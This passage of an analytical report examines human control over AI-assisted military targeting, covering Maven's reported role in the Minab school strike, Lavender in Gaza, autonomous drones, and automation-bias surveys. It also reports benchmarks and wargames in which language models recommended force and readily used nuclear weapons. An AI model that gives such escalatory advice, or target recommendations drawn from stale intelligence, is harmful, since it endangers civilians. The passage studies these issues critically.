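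Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) explained that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for analysts, but does not create targets directly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike that killed children at a school in Minab.

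### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The number of deaths remains uncertain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

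Some early explanations of the strike have little support. President Trump suggested on March 9 that Iran might have Tomahawks, the type of American cruise missile that hit the compound. No American official has offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Al Jazeera (2026) concluded three days after the strike that the attack on the school was probably deliberate. The first American findings came later and offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone intending to bomb a school.

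According to those findings, the US military was working from old intelligence and believed that the school's site was part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had put the United States at fault and that the military had then opened a formal investigation. Several news organizations with their own official sources have given much the same account, so it is probably right, though it may be incomplete.

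Reports disagree about what part AI played in the deadly strike on an Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and says the early speculation about AI was wrong. According to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a Bloomberg investigation published in September reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than this finding. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

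Much of this disagreement is about wording. If an analyst accepts an AI recommendation based on an old map, both "overreliance on AI" and "human error" correctly describe the mistake.

The accounts also conflict over whether the software gave a warning. Developments Today says the intelligence database had never recorded the school's construction and gave Maven the location without any warning. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking again, and that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". CNN's version has better sources. If it is correct, a rule requiring human approval would not have helped, because the people using the software were already ignoring its warnings.

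A careful person could have found the mistake, perhaps with a few minutes of online searching, because the school had a colorful website and had been visible online for years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows the United States failed to take all the feasible precautions required by the law of war. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

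David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is well placed to know how American forces normally work, but he was not part of the operation. Even if he is right, that would not show that anyone looked at this particular target before the missile was launched. The approval may have come weeks before the war, or an officer may have approved the whole base as one target.

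The investigation could answer this, but as of November 26, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published it. In April the independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also put off a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results on July 13.

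### When approval adds little

A person who approves a target can catch a mistake only by looking at something the software hasn't already taken into account. The Israeli officer who found the exam list did so by opening the file behind the recommendation. A colleague who only confirmed that a target was male learned nothing about whether he was a militant. If American officers checked the Minab site against the same old database from which it had been selected, they would have found a match.

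Time matters mostly because it lets people look for this independent evidence. An extra hour rereading an outdated record would not have saved the school, but a phone call to someone with a recent photograph might have. Experiments on automation bias are relevant to how often people look for such evidence.

Human control also requires someone who is willing to stop a strike. In CNN's account of Minab, there was a warning, but people wanted to move fast. In the Gaza accounts, the army wanted a steady supply of targets, and an analyst who spent half an hour on each would have slowed it down. Both militaries could truthfully say that a human approved the attacks.

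This makes it harder to compare countries by whether they keep a human in the loop. A drone that picks its own target on an empty airfield may put fewer civilians at risk than 37,000 human approvals made in 20 seconds each. Campaigners are right that the drone raises a separate problem, because no one considers the particular person it kills, though the man Lavender marked because of his name got little more consideration.

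### Regime or circumstance

Robert Work supposed that how much an army delegates to machines depends on its country's type of government. The cases in the table help test whether that explains the differences better than circumstances such as jamming and a shortage of soldiers.

| Case | Government | Pressure on the army | What people reportedly did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
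| Russian Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Authoritarian | Jamming; pilots are prime targets | Chose the gas station and left the exact target to the drone | Strong that nobody was steering; moderate on how the drone chose |
| Ukrainian drones in Crimea, 2026 | Democratic | Jamming; too few soldiers | Launched a drone that chose its own target | Fairly strong, from a former minister on the record, but with few details |
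| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | Democratic | Demand for many targets after a surprise attack | Approved targets in as little as 20 seconds | Fairly strong, from six insiders, though the army denies much of it |
| Maven in Iran, 2026 | Democratic | A very fast opening campaign | Approved targets, in at least one case from outdated intelligence | Moderate, from leaks about an unpublished inquiry |

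The first two cases are the most useful comparison because the two armies are fighting the same war under similar jamming. Although one answers to an autocrat and the other to an elected government, both were testing drones that choose their own targets by the summer of 2026. This fits an explanation based on circumstances better than one based on regime type. It also fits the theory of emulation, since each army studies the other's wreckage and copies what works.

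Regime type may still explain some of the difference between Russia and Ukraine. Russia has tried its drones on gas stations in a city, and Bondar found that it kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Fedorov described Ukraine's weapon as still in testing, and there are no reports that it has killed anyone. But the difference may reflect Russia's willingness to attack civilians more than a particular willingness to trust machines, since it has also struck Ukrainian cities for years with missiles that people aimed.

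Circumstances explain the American case less well. The United States was not short of soldiers, was far from the fighting and helped to choose the day the war began. Its commanders had a military reason to hit many targets at once, before Iran could move or hide its forces, but they were not under the kind of pressure Ukraine is. Israel's case falls in between. It had just suffered the deadliest attack in its history, but it controlled the air over Gaza and could have bombed more slowly.

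The comparison is also lopsided because the available evidence differs by political system. Israeli and American officers talked to reporters about how people approved targets. Russian officers rarely do, so most of the evidence about Russia comes from wreckage, which can show that a drone had no antenna but not how carefully anyone considered the target. Russia may have its own version of Lavender with even less checking. With so few cases, one can say only that democracies have not reliably kept people in careful control of targeting, and that regime type alone is a poor predictor of which states delegate targeting.

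No comparable evidence exists for China. Its last major war was with Vietnam in 1979, long before modern military AI, and in its deadliest recent clash, with Indian troops in 2020, soldiers fought mainly with clubs and stones. No Chinese officer has had to choose among 1,000 proposed targets on the first day of a war, and no foreign investigator has taken apart a Chinese drone after a PLA attack. Other armies have used Chinese-made drones in combat, but that use reflects those armies' orders, not the PLA's.

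Peacetime documents may reveal little about how much control humans will have in a war. An analyst who read Directive 3000.09 in January 2026 would have learned almost nothing about how American officers would use Maven a month later, because the directive appears not to cover such software. China publishes much less than the United States, so a forecast of what the PLA would do in a war is even more likely to be wrong, whether it predicts more human control or less.

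## What surveys and simulations show about national differences

Surveys and experiments allow a more direct comparison of countries than wars or official documents do, because people in each country answer the same question. In those that include China, support for autonomous weapons is somewhat higher there, but people within each country differ much more than the national averages do. Comparisons of American and Chinese language models are similarly limited by differences among models from the same country. Most of them also measure how aggressive a model's advice is, not whether a person would have to approve each attack.

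### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias among about 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

1. Participants learn to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practice on five pictures and find out each time whether they were right.
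2. They then see ten pictures with part of the aircraft hidden, and have 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one.
3. In most rounds a "team member" gives a second opinion. It is either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and has either had extensive testing and training or is still undergoing it. The advice is right or wrong at random.
4. Participants keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners overestimating what they know. The estimate for people with the most background is based on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

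The study controls for country but does not give a rate for each one, so it can't settle whether nationality matters more than knowledge. Its main statistical model, which includes country, age, education and task difficulty, explains only about 2% of the variation in whether people changed their answers. Nationality could still matter, because single yes-or-no choices are very hard to predict. If people changed their answers 18% of the time in half the countries and 28% in the other half, country alone would explain less than 1.5% of the variation, even though that ten-point gap would be slightly larger than the one between the peak and the bottom of the knowledge curve. The Chinese and Russian samples also included only urban adults, who may have used more AI than rural adults there.

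Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a second opinion, so changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias.

### Cadets and officers

Future officers did better on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%.

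Both groups were much more likely to ignore good advice. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of all the trials analyzed, and the public did so in 45.1%. Some may have trusted their own judgment instead. But rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

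Military training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the public, although this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. They took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets, who took part for a little course credit, were also under less pressure than an officer would be in a war.

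Surveys of American military personnel also suggest caution. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. No equivalent survey of Chinese officers or cadets appears to have been published. Such a survey would allow the most useful comparison, but the PLA is unlikely to let foreign researchers conduct one.

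### Opinion polls that include China

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table compares ratings for two of these uses, AI that suggests attacks during combat and an AI defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last column gives average agreement, also out of 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

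| Country | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Difference | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 0.22 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 0.42 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 0.25 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 0.28 | 6.14 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 0.36 | 6.12 |
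| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 0.65 | 6.17 |
| Britain | 4.45 | 3.89 | 0.56 | 6.13 |

Chinese respondents were 0.67 points more accepting of the autonomous system than Americans were, but they were also 0.57 points more favorable to AI that only makes suggestions. So most of the gap reflects a more positive view of military AI in general, and only about 0.1 points of it comes from removing the human. By this measure, removing the human bothered Chinese respondents more than it did Taiwanese, Spanish, Italian or Finnish ones. The comparison is rough because the two questions also differ in other ways, such as whether the AI is attacking or defending.

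General optimism about AI fits the pattern better than regime type or external threat. Across all nine countries combined, the best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society, which was strongest in China and Taiwan and weak in Finland. Regime type doesn't explain the pattern well, since democratic Taiwan gave the autonomous system the highest score of all. Taiwan could be responding to the threat from China, but Finland has a long border with Russia and gave the system a lower score than the United States did.

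Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in overall support for the six uses; the rest is among people in the same country. If a Chinese and an American respondent were picked at random, the Chinese respondent would be more favorable to the autonomous system roughly six times out of ten.

The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. On average, people in eight of the nine countries leaned toward accepting a system that destroys enemy units by itself, but also agreed that machines should never decide about life and death alone. Perhaps "enemy units" made them think of tanks more than of the people inside, or perhaps they saw defense as different. A pollster could report that the Chinese public accepts killer robots or that it rejects them, depending on which of the two questions they used.

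Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that found the same pattern. Support was highest in China, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

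Beliefs about a rival may matter more. In a Gallup poll of Americans, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if respondents thought another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

### Can Chinese respondents answer freely?

Polls in China have problems that larger samples don't solve. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, which reports on a 2025 survey there, lists the difficulty of drawing a representative sample, a closed media environment and possible self-censorship.

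The sample in *Beyond Killer Robots* came from a panel of internet users who earn points for answering surveys. Ipsos set quotas for age, sex and region, and loosened them slightly in China and Taiwan to finish on time. Quotas can give a sample the right number of women over 60, but all of them will be internet users.

Self-censorship is harder to detect. Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. Some Chinese respondents may have answered out of pride, some because they had seen little criticism of their country, and some out of caution, but the survey can't separate these groups.

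Self-censorship could make Chinese support for autonomous weapons look higher or lower than it is. A nervous respondent might praise any weapon the PLA could have, or might repeat the official position that weapons must stay under human control. The PLA also doesn't answer to voters, so even an accurate poll would be a poor guide to its plans.

### Language models in the same crises

Researchers can ask language models the same question thousands of times, which makes the models easy to compare. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. A quarter of the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest covered intervention, cooperation and alliances.

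In one scenario, a country declares a border treaty void because it considers the treaty unequal and wants to keep the key natural resources in the disputed area. The model must advise it either to accept the border or to send troops to occupy the area. The researchers repeated the question with different pairs of countries, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico. They measured escalation by how often a model chose force, meaning an attack, a blockade, a clash or a declaration of war. The table gives the results when there were only two options.

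| Model | Developer | How often it chose force |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba, China | More than 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta, United States | More than 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google, United States | More than 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta, United States | Not significantly different from Claude |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral, France | Not significantly different from Claude |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | About 15% |
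| GPT-4o | OpenAI, United States | About 15% |

Newer models have replaced all seven, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The scores also depended heavily on the options the models were given. When the researchers added the option of threatening force, Gemini mostly chose it and no longer looked especially aggressive.

The advice also varied with the country receiving it. When given two options, one Chinese model (Qwen2) and two American ones (Gemini and the smaller Llama) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. Jensen and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which may include a great deal of writing about American and British wars.

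*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses newer models, and more Chinese ones, to simulate a crisis over the sovereignty of Greenland. It tests DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi from China; GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 from the United States; and Mistral Large 3 from France. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already released successors to their models. The study counts a round as escalation if the model makes a military move, applies economic pressure, uses harsher rhetoric or withdraws from the alliance, so harsher rhetoric counts as much as a military move.

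The Chinese models escalated in systematically different patterns from the Western ones. But all eight models escalated more when the instructions framed the crisis in terms of coercion, and framing it in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation.

Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which models recommended different actions in a wargame when given prompts with nearly the same meaning. The language of the prompt may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of a language can make a model more restrained, and the advice in its subtitle is to ask in Japanese. This is a particular problem for national comparisons because the CSIS benchmark tested Qwen2 only in English, while a Chinese staff officer would presumably ask in Chinese.

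### Experts and models in one wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) describes a wargame that bears more directly on human control. Human experts and language models played the American side in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which a US aircraft carrier and its escorts meet many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, players choose a response and set the rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learn that the weapon didn't work as intended and must plan their next response. Players are randomly assigned to face a China that wants to escalate or one that wants to keep the status quo.

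According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. A model's responses are therefore an uncertain guide even to how the people whose role it is playing would respond.

Setting the rules of engagement means deciding how far to trust the weapon, and most crisis simulations leave that decision out. A model's recommendation of a blockade doesn't show who would approve each shot. A country's aggression doesn't determine how much human control it keeps, since an officer could approve every shot in a very aggressive war and a very cautious country could defend itself with an autonomous battery.

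The same game would be much more informative if Chinese officers played the Chinese side and set rules for a weapon of their own. The PLA also runs war simulations with a virtual AI commander in Shijiazhuang, but outsiders can't test it on this scenario and compare the results.

### From a model's answers to a country's doctrine

A Chinese model might reflect Chinese strategic thinking, since it was trained on more Chinese text than its American rivals and its developers must follow Chinese law. If it did, we would expect models from the same country to resemble each other more than they resemble foreign ones.

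The CSIS results don't fit this. If "more than 40%" means 40%, and the larger Llama matched Claude at 15%, the five American models average 25%, which is 15 points below Qwen2. But the American models differ from each other by as much as 25 points, which is more than the gap between their average and Qwen2. Qwen2 is the only Chinese model, so the variation within China can't be measured.

The two Llama models show most clearly that a difference between models need not reflect a difference in military doctrine. Both come from Meta and differ mainly in size, yet the smaller one chose force at a 26% higher rate when there were three options.

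*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also found differences among American models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced, played out simulated nuclear crises, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack. Each behaved in its own characteristic way, but all three readily used nuclear weapons. American presidents have faced several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, so these models are poor evidence of American doctrine too.

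The Greenland study is better evidence of a national difference because it includes three Chinese models. But researchers can run a simulation so many times that even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. To support a conclusion about countries, the gap between the Chinese and American models would have to be large compared with the differences within each group. Even then, the gap might come from the companies' training methods, because they build these models mainly for office workers and programmers rather than for military use.

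Some PLA experts complained that one DeepSeek model was too aggressive in assigning targets. This is evidence against treating models as a guide to doctrine, because the experts would be unlikely to object to a model that matched their own doctrine.

A model's tendencies could still influence a war if officers rely on its advice. If a Chinese headquarters asks a model for three responses to an American patrol and all three involve force, the commander may choose the mildest without considering a diplomatic protest. An American headquarters could have the same problem with an American model.
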